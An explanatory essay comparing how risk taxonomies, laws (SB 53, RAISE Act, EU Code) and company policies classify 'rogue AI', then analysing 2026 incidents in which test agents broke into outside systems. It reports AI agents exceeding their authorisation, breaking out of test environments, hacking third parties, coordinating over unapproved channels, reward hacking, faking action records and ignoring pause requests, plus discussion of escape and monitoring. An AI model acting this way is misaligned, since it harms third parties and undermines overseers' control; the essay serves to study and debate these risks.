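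### What happens when each risk gets several labels?

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced a database of risks taken from other people's lists. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including the three lists above. Slattery and colleagues found that some lists sorted risks by cause and others by the resulting harm, and that no single set of headings could fit both. So they classified each risk twice, once by cause and once by harm.

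They revised Yampolskiy's grid over three rounds until it could describe the causes of the risks in their collection. The final version has three columns, each with a category for unclear or mixed cases. The percentages are shares of the 1,480 risks whose descriptions contained enough information to classify them.

| Column | First option | Second option | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: who or what causes the risk? | Human, 38% | AI, 42% | 20% |
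| Intent: is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, 35% | Unintentional, 35% | 30% |
| Timing: when does it happen? | Before deployment, 13% | After deployment, 62% | 25% |

The most important change was to classify the entity that causes a risk separately from its intent. Yampolskiy's "on purpose" meant that a person had acted on purpose, so there was no obvious category for an AI that does harm on purpose. In the repository, 18% of risks involve humans who intentionally cause harm after deployment, the largest share for any combination of entity, intent and timing. Another 14% involve AI that causes harm unintentionally after deployment, and 5% involve AI that does so intentionally. The fictional machine that turns on its makers belongs in that 5%. An AI that escaped from its developer during testing would belong in the group for intentional harm by AI before deployment,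 which contains less than 2% of the risks.

The climate agent is harder to place because recording intent in its own column doesn't settle whose intent it is. Slattery and colleagues count a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of "an entity pursuing a goal". The agent expected the deaths, so its behaviour was intentional, but for the people who gave the order the deaths were unintentional. Slattery and colleagues' examples of intentional risks include an AI that somebody has programmed to deceive, where the intention seems to be the programmer's.

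The killing agent is also hard to classify in the entity column. A human gave the order and the AI chose the victims, but each risk can have only one entity. A researcher could choose "human" or "other", which includes harm that arises from humans and AI interacting. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between human and AI oversimplifies, since many risks come from both. They also labelled each risk as its original author presented it, without guessing the intent. The same scenario could therefore get different labels if two authors worded it differently.

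The classification by harm has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The killing agent would go under malicious actors and misuse, in the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The climate agent would go under the safety and failures of AI systems, in the subdomain for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The neighbouring subdomain, for AI with dangerous capabilities, is the closest match to Bengio's idea of a potentially rogue AI. Like his idea, it doesn't depend on the origin, since according to its description those capabilities may cause mass harm because of malicious people, misaligned systems or failures.

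Slattery and colleagues say that their domains overlap, but they put each risk only in the most relevant one. For example, they usually treat autonomous weapons as misuse because in most cases people decide to use them, though they acknowledge that the weapons can also malfunction or escape control and cause unintended harm. The International AI Safety Report does the reverse with loss of control, grouping the deliberate cases with accidents.

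The percentages measure how often authors list a kind of risk, not how likely or severe it is. A single researcher classified each risk, consulting the team when necessary, and Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether outsiders would choose the same labels. Some disagreement seems likely, since the killing agent and the climate agent are hard to classify.

### Does a single list have to count rogue AI twice?

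The next table applies each scheme to the three agents. The original authors don't discuss these exact cases, so some entries are uncertain.

| Scheme | Killing agent | Freed agent | Climate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Malicious use | Malicious use | Rogue AIs |
| Yampolskiy | On purpose | On purpose | By mistake |
| *TASRA* | Criminal or state weaponization | Worse than expected | Worse than expected, or willful indifference |
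| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human or other, intentional | Human or other, unintentional | AI, intentional or unintentional |
| Slattery and colleagues, by harm | Weapons and mass harm | Probably AI pursuing its own goals | AI pursuing its own goals |

Hendrycks and his co-authors count rogue AI twice because their list puts one kind of system, rogue AI, beside three kinds of human failure, and those failures can produce such a system. Critch and Russell sort consistently by accountability, so in principle each case goes in one place, but rogue AI then has no category of its own. Someone who wanted to know how serious the danger of rogue AI was would have to collect cases from several types and leave out the ones that didn't involve an autonomous system.

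Another option is to sort only by the kind of harm, as *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) does. Based on a review of 86 academic documents, it lists 13 categories of large-scale risk and keeps 50 sources of risk, such as opaque AI networks and unclear responsibility, in a separate list. Its "Control" category covers AI that acts against human interests because of "misalignment, loss of control, or rogue AI scenarios". All three agents could go in this category, whatever their origin.

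But the killing agent and the climate agent might both use a virus, and another category, "Warfare", covers AI that makes biological and other weapons of mass destruction more effective. Either agent could therefore again fall under two categories, this time because it is both a dangerous system and a dangerous weapon. The description of "Control" also lists misalignment, loss of control and rogue AI as if they were separate causes, though the climate agent could easily be an example of all three. Uuk and colleagues have one heading for rogue AI but don't settle how the terms under it are related.

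Using several columns mostly avoids the double counting, because each scenario is one row however many labels it has. A researcher could record the killing agent once and note in separate columns that a human wanted the deaths and that it caused mass harm. The repository allows only one entity and one domain per row, which still forces some choices, but its columns separate facts that Hendrycks and his co-authors combine under one heading.

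The repository's extra detail has considerable drawbacks. Its three columns for cause have three options each, which gives 27 combinations, and with 24 subdomains there are 648 possible classifications. Hendrycks and his co-authors deliberately wrote a simplified account for a wide audience, and most people could remember their four headings. More columns also mean more gaps. About 8% of the risks in the repository have "other" in all three columns, which leaves unclear who caused the risk, whether anyone meant it and when it happened.

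The repository's 648 combinations aren't enough to pick out rogue AI in Bengio's sense, because the repository has no column for autonomy and doesn't record severity. A search for harm caused by AI would also return biased lending programs, and it would miss the killing agent if somebody had labelled it "human". Finding every rogue AI would take at least two more columns, one for whether a human approves each action and one for whether the harm could reach a large fraction of humanity.

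## How do laws and company safety policies describe the same danger?

California, New York and the European Union all have rules for the most powerful AI models, but their definitions of danger don't use the term "rogue AI". A law has to make clear who must do what and when, so it needs tests that a company's lawyers can apply. These tests mostly concern what a model does or how much damage results, and rarely depend on whether a human wanted the damage.

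### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The statute's central term is "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, not counting falls in share prices.

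The model must also do one of three things, which California State Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis of the bill, sets out in the same words as the statute:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the act is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
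- It evades the control of its developer or its user.

The short names for these are the weapons clause, the unsupervised-conduct clause and the evasion clause. The threshold is far lower than Bengio's, since 51 deaths are a tiny fraction of humanity. It is close to the 1.4 billion dollars at which Stix and colleagues start to use the term loss of control.

The climate agent falls under the unsupervised-conduct clause because knowingly releasing a lethal virus would be murder if a human did it. The agent that a programmer sets free falls under the evasion clause if enough harm is likely to follow. The programmer approves of its escape, but the clause covers evading the "developer or user", so evading either one is enough.

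The killing agent is hard to classify under these clauses. If its owner gives one order and walks away, the unsupervised-conduct clause applies. But if he reads a report every evening and can call the agent off, he arguably provides meaningful oversight. The weapons clause would still cover a virus, although "assistance" is a poor description of an agent that does all the work. If the agent used drones with ordinary explosives and evaded nobody, the massacre would fall outside all three clauses on a literal reading, though the owner would still have committed murder.

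No clause of the definition depends on whether a human intended the harm. The legislature's findings refer to risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the three categories in the International AI Safety Report, but the definition does not separate the two.

Intent still matters indirectly, because whether a killing is murder usually depends on what the killer knew or wanted. An officer who fired missiles because of a false radar reading might not be a murderer, so the nuclear agent that makes the same mistake might not meet the unsupervised-conduct clause either. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity, so its definition probably wouldn't cover an American nuclear system anyway.

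The words "single incident" can also exclude gradual harm. If companies slowly handed every important decision to AI systems, as in Critch and Russell's production web, there might never be an identifiable incident. Bengio would consider it a catastrophe if an AI imposed a permanent tyranny without killing or robbing anyone, but that wouldn't reach either threshold.

A separate term, "critical safety incident", determines what developers must report. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and also three events with no minimum of 50 victims:

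- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or removes them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- People lose control of a model and this causes death or injury. The statute doesn't define "loss of control".
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test that researchers designed to provoke the behaviour.

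Only the deception event requires no injury or damage. It is the closest thing in the statute to Bengio's "potentially rogue" because it covers a warning sign, but it leaves out dangerous models that haven't yet deceived anybody.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, it closely tracks California's law.

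The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains California's three clauses almost word for word, with the same thresholds. An agent that counts as a catastrophic risk in one state should therefore count as one in the other.

Neither legislature defined "meaningful" oversight. An official who signs an AI system's recommendations without reading them hardly provides it, so the clause could well apply even though the system isn't autonomous. The clause probably doesn't apply to an autonomous agent that chooses its own steps while an attentive operator watches and can intervene. Under both laws, then, formal approval matters less than whether a human could notice a problem and act on it.

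New York's findings omit the phrase about malicious uses and malfunctions, but the cause of the harm still matters in the law's section on violations. A large developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. If a criminal had ordered the agent to kill, the developer could blame him. This argument would probably matter most in lawsuits under other laws, because both states' laws penalize developers for failing to publish documents or report incidents, making misleading statements, and breaking their own safety frameworks, but not for the deaths themselves.

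New York's law also defines "person", and therefore "developer", to include only individuals and non-governmental organisations, so a government that trained its own model to carry out a massacre would have no duties under it.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

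European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents with such materials, for example by making them easier for malicious people |
| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
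| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers |

This definition of loss of control resembles those in the International AI Safety Reports, although it doesn't require that control be hard to regain. It depends on whether people can still control the model, whereas California's evasion clause depends on what the model does to escape their control. The definition can apply even if nobody dies. Unlike the American clauses, it could cover a model that people can no longer shut down but that has so far behaved well.

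The other three risks concern what a model enables. The killing agent with its virus falls under the biological risk, but it isn't a clear case of loss of control as long as its owner can call it off. The freed agent is a clear case, because the programmer told it to resist shutdown. The climate agent falls under the biological risk, which covers accidents as well as attacks, and also under loss of control if nobody can stop it.

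The Code lists the causes separately, as "sources" of systemic risk. These include the number and motivation of people who might misuse a model, the level of human oversight, and a model's tendency to seek power or to act without regard to the law. Misalignment appears twice, once as misalignment with human intent and once as misalignment with human values. This distinction is close to Korinek and Balwit's between direct and social alignment, and it means the list covers the killing agent's fault, which many accounts of misalignment leave out.

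Its glossary also uses one term for both theft and escape. "(Self-)exfiltration" covers a transfer of weights out of secure storage by an unauthorised person, the model itself, or both. "Insider threats" likewise include disgruntled employees and AI models. Both terms fit Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights.

### What the companies' policies cover

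Company safety policies start from what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares about a dozen policies, lists *capability thresholds* first among their shared features. These are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protections. Like Bengio's term "superdangerous", they describe only ability.

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI divided the danger into "two major categories", malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). These are close to DeepMind's categories of misuse and misalignment, and maliciously releasing an uncontrollable agent again falls under both.

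The version of xAI's safety policy that took effect on 30 June 2026 replaces the categories of malicious use and loss of control with the EU's four risks, which xAI (2026) acknowledges may overlap. It still describes safeguards under the two old categories. Against malicious use, xAI trains models to refuse harmful requests, adds standing instructions and filters what users ask. To reduce the risk of losing control, it measures tendencies such as deception and excessive flattery. It calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative", but points out that many of them assume abilities it already tracks because of malicious users. For example, a model might hack into servers to copy itself. One test of hacking skill can therefore help assess both risks.

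An agent that attacks alone is harder to classify. xAI's section on cyberattacks concentrates on what models could do "in concert with human actors", and it isn't obvious how well that phrase fits an attack that a person orders but takes no further part in.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the EU Code, and merged their definitions. The framework's definition of loss of control includes people being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model, a model evading its developer or user, and a model autonomously doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The last part comes from SB 53's clause on unsupervised conduct, which California legislators kept separate from evasion.

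Because of the merger, OpenAI counts an agent that kills on its owner's orders as a loss-of-control risk, even if it would stop when the owner told it to. The label therefore no longer shows whether anyone can stop the system, which is what most other definitions use it for. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) avoids this, at least in its headings, by setting separate capability thresholds for advanced autonomy and for loss of control.

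OpenAI also grades models in tiers, and the top tier in three of its four categories involves autonomy. For cyberattacks, it includes a model that plans and carries out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. For biological threats, it includes a model that can complete the whole production cycle without human intervention. For loss of control, it includes a model that outperforms the best human experts, works alone for long periods and hides well enough that monitoring can't rule out evasion. A single AI agent that kills people could reach all three tiers. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

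This framework does not replace OpenAI's older internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI still describes as the foundation of its approach. That policy tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical ones. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. If that is right, the policy would have required safeguards against people misusing a model with outstanding biological skills, but not against the model's own bad goals. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the policy again, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out protection against "misuse and misalignment" together for models the company releases to the public.

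### One malicious user, five texts

Suppose a man pays for access to a model from a company with billions in revenue. He bypasses its safeguards, orders an agent to cut the power to a city's hospitals and let nobody stop it, and leaves it running. The agent breaks into the grid's computers and cuts the power, and 60 patients die.

| Text | Where the case belongs | Who has to act | What they do afterwards |
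|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unsupervised conduct, and evasion if the agent escapes the developer's control | The developer | Report to the state within 15 days of discovering the incident |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | The developer | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| EU Code | Cyber offence, and loss of control if people can't stop the agent | The provider, if it signed the Code | Send a first report within 5 days, or 2 if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption |
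| OpenAI's framework | Cyber offence and loss of control | OpenAI, if the model is its own | Investigate the cause, contain the incident and report where the law requires |
| xAI's framework | Offensive cybersecurity, and perhaps loss of control | xAI, if the model is its own | Possibly close the user's account or shut the system down, and report where the law requires |

In both states, the developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The man has no duties under any of the five, though he has presumably committed several crimes. Legislators put the duties on developers, who know the most about the model and can sometimes cut the agent off. Closing one account may be enough to stop it if it runs on the company's servers, but that won't help if the man stole the weights.

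If the agent had attacked the hospitals because of a flaw in its training, the developer's deadlines would be the same and only the contents of the report would differ. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code's text, requires developers to analyse the root cause of an incident, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. That analysis would include the man's instructions. The Code's signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier to report one before anyone has established who was at fault.

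If the man instead stays at his keyboard and approves every command, the same 60 people die, but he now supplies meaningful oversight. The attack involves no biological or similar weapon, and the model evades nobody. On a literal reading, the attack is then neither a catastrophic risk nor a critical safety incident in California or New York, so the developer needn't report it under either law. The EU Code still requires a report, because its deadlines apply whenever a model's involvement led to such harm "directly or indirectly".

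If the freed agent copies its own weights to a rented computer and then harms no one, the provider must still report it within five days under the EU Code, which counts self-exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach. In the two American states, the theft of weights and the loss of control are reportable only when someone dies or is hurt. Otherwise, the developer would have to report the escape only if the agent had deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A warning would be most useful when an escaped model could kill millions but hasn't yet done anything violent, and the deception exception may or may not cover that case.

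California's reporting duty also depends on how much computation was used to train the model. A murderer who trained his own frontier model would count as its developer and would have 15 days to report the killings to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If he had used slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations, he wouldn't have that duty. California's legislators recognised this gap in general terms, writing in their findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

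## Did the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 go rogue?

The agents did not go rogue by Bengio's definition, because the harm they did was nowhere near catastrophic. Others use the word more loosely. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites a BBC headline that OpenAI's AI "went rogue", and *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, by the security experts Schneier and Raghavan (2026), applies the phrase to the same event. In this everyday sense, an AI goes rogue when it does something the people in charge of it hadn't allowed.

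### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't plan to release. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the agents without the safeguards it puts on its public products because it wanted to measure the agents' full abilities. It intended them to work in isolation, with no internet access.

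Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the instructions allowed each agent to use only one particular weakness in the software. Many tasks could not be solved that way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

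On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have raised any scores.

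Nobody had authorised the agents to communicate, leave their test environments, use other people's credentials or enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July in its technical report. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (processes that handle its datasets), took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

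Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about 400,000 dollars. OpenAI chose the period they studied and could remove non-public information from what they published. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do much of the reading. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The number of agents on the message board is therefore more reliable than any account of why they acted.

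### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations.

In each run, Claude had to find a flag by breaking into a fictional target. The prompt said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where to look. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests. Claude could therefore reach real companies without defeating any barrier, though nobody had authorised an attack on them.

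| Model | What it did | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Carried on in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public registry | The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials from one of them to go further into a security company | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
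| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to that application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The newest model behaved best. Anthropic considers this consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but concedes that three uncontrolled cases can't establish such a trend.

### Agents that nobody had asked to hack

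In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had also got into Australian and US government databases. The Australian one apparently belonged to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists Medicare among the systems that unauthorised users can reach. *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) quotes New York Times reporting that the agents had "relatively mundane" instructions to collect data and turned to hacking when they struggled to get it from websites. The passages it quotes describe the agents' behaviour but don't quantify the damage.

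These cases are smaller news than the Hugging Face attack but in one way more informative, because the agents' task didn't involve hacking. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that most of the activity the company had reviewed was routine research, such as reading public web pages, and that its models often consult government websites as authoritative sources.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, had similar trouble with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes how the models tried to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project.

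*Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) describes a government in the Asia-Pacific that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. If an attacker sent the swarm, this was misuse rather than an AI going rogue.

### Rogue, potentially rogue or neither?

OpenAI's agents clearly met Bengio's condition of autonomy, since no human approved their steps and they set many of their own subgoals. They fell short of his definition of a rogue AI only because the harm was too small. Whether they were *potentially* rogue depends on what they could have done. The skills they used to break into one company's servers might do far more damage if used against hospitals or power grids, but breaking into a software company doesn't show that an agent could harm a large fraction of humanity.

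It is also unclear whether Bengio's definition should apply to each agent or to the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The definition could miss what the agents were able to do together if it is applied to one agent at a time. But the agents did not always cooperate, and some blocked one another's work or ignored requests to pause.

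*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* defines rogue AI without requiring a minimum level of harm. Under that definition, OpenAI's agents probably were rogue, because they pursued a goal, cheating on a test, against the interests of the company that relied on the test. Anthropic's agents are a weaker case, because Anthropic writes that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

Some journalists used "loss of control" instead. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* quotes the reporter Sam Schechner, who called the July attack one of the first real examples of a loss-of-control scenario. The attack doesn't meet the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires control to be extremely costly or impossible to regain. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and it began to stop the test runs that day. It later took the research model out of use. Stix and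 colleagues would presumably classify the episode as a deviation, their category for harm that is fairly easy to contain.

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, shut the agents out of Hugging Face's systems on 13 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. So for most of the attack, OpenAI could have switched the agents off but didn't know that it needed to.

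### Misalignment or a badly designed test?

The Hugging Face attack was an accident in the wide sense, since no human wanted it. It also fits Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't want. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but continued, "Yet goal solution." The agents' written reasoning may not reflect everything that produced their behaviour, but the attack still comes close to a textbook case of misalignment, because Shah and colleagues use "know" in a broad sense that doesn't require consciousness.

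OpenAI had asked each agent to attack a single test program in a single way, which did not give the agents permission to attack other systems. A few agents that found the message board refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

Training seems to have contributed to the break-ins. OpenAI found that during one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and that the training then rewarded this. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, the same fault its boat-racing AI had. Another cause was that the agents rarely gave up, even on hopeless tasks, and turned to riskier methods the longer they worked.

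OpenAI's later results are good evidence that the test conditions made all this much worse. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The model was still part of the problem, because the safeguards were holding back a tendency it already had. Fixing only the test would leave that tendency in place whenever someone ran the model without the safeguards.

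Anthropic, by contrast, considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, similarly attributes them to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. One commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) went further and said that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

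That is mostly fair for the research model, which stopped. Its developer had given it false information, so Shah and colleagues would probably call the break-in a mistake. Mythos 5 had also been given false information, but it went to such lengths to publish its package, including several failed attempts to get money for a phone number, that Anthropic itself calls the behaviour less than ideal.

Anthropic writes that when a model recognised a system as real and kept going, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. This excuse is weakest for Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on, but Anthropic reports that reasoning in only two of them. A mistake by Anthropic and Irregular put the model on the internet, but misalignment seems the better word for what it did after it recognised that the company was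 real.

### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

Sourbut, writing on 9 October, thinks that "rogue AI" now covers too many things for people to discuss them sensibly. He warns that confusing them could make people overreact in some ways and underreact in others. He divides rogue activity into four types:

- **Breaking in:** an AI gains unauthorised access to somebody's system, as human criminals do every day.
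- **Breaking out:** an AI leaves the environment in which people meant to contain it.
- **Full escape.**
- **Insider infiltration.**

The first two, breaking out and breaking in, have happened, and Sourbut says the others remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby. OpenAI's agents did both in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems but didn't have to break out first, because nothing was keeping them off the internet. An agent that copied its weights to a computer its developer couldn't reach would presumably count as a full escape. Anthropic states that Claude neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to leave its test environment. Sourbut uses the Hugging Face attack as his running example, so for him an AI can be rogue without doing catastrophic harm.

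His types, like Bengio's definition, describe what a system does and not why it does it. This makes them easier to apply soon after an incident, when investigators may know which computers an agent entered but not why. They also help to compare dangers. Cybercriminals already break into systems all the time, and companies have ways to limit the damage, but a full escape might leave nobody able to shut the agent down.

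### Does "rogue" excuse the companies?

Higgins thinks people should stop calling agents rogue. He argues that the word implies an independent decision to do something prohibited, and that software can't make one. OpenAI could have told its agents not to hack into private servers. When journalists write as if the agents chose to misbehave, they give the company a way to avoid responsibility for what it built and ran.

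A technology law and ethics scholar makes a similar argument in Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*. The title refers to the 1983 film in which a teenager starts what he thinks is a video game on a military computer that can launch nuclear missiles. The scholar writes that computer scientists have known for decades that software with a goal but no stated limits will pursue every available option. Headlines about rogue agents suggest that the companies that made them could have done little to control them.

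OpenAI's own chronology supports this complaint, because it records warnings and staff decisions that the phrase "gone rogue" doesn't convey. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff investigated again. Their repairs wiped an earlier message board, but the leaders of the response didn't grasp what the board meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of the agents' reasoning on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

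The argument about unstated limits fits some incidents better than others. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Higgins was mainly discussing the government databases, where a plain instruction not to hack might also have helped. In the Hugging Face incident, however, the instructions limited OpenAI's agents to one weakness, and the agents spent days trying to get around that limit.

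The claim that AI can't act independently is also too strong. An agent may have no will or desires, but no person chose Hugging Face as the target. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* says that safety researchers don't mean consciousness when they say an agent has gone rogue.

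Calling an AI rogue does not have to excuse anyone. Bengio lists corner cutting among the origins of rogue AI, and laws in California, New York and the EU make the developer responsible for reporting, regardless of what the agent did. But most people who read "AI goes rogue" in a headline don't have Bengio's definition in mind, so Higgins is right about the headline even if he is wrong about the concept.

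Other labels have drawbacks too. Willison's "accidental attack" makes clear that OpenAI didn't want to harm Hugging Face, but it suggests a slip, even though hundreds of agents worked for days to get further into Hugging Face's systems. A headline could avoid both problems by naming OpenAI and what it failed to do, for example that OpenAI's agents hacked another company during a test that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring.

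### Was it a warning shot?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get round technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, considers it the clearest warning shot so far that AI is nearing levels where it could become catastrophically dangerous. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, says it might be the last such warning we get.

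The best evidence for their view is how easily the agents drew one another into the attack. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. They write that, in general, the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

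Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. This is roughly what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and it arose here from a goal as minor as passing a test.

Wijk and colleagues found faked records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same investigation, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. This is reassuring about the agents' aims, but the same way of faking records could also fool a person who relied on them.

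Sceptics reply that none of this shows a machine turning against people. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cybersecurity expert says that "capability is not the same thing as intent" and blames careless engineers. He adds that such announcements also show off how capable the companies' models are. That is a reason to discount what the companies say about the future, but a weaker reason to doubt the account of the attack, because Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and outside investigators read the transcripts.

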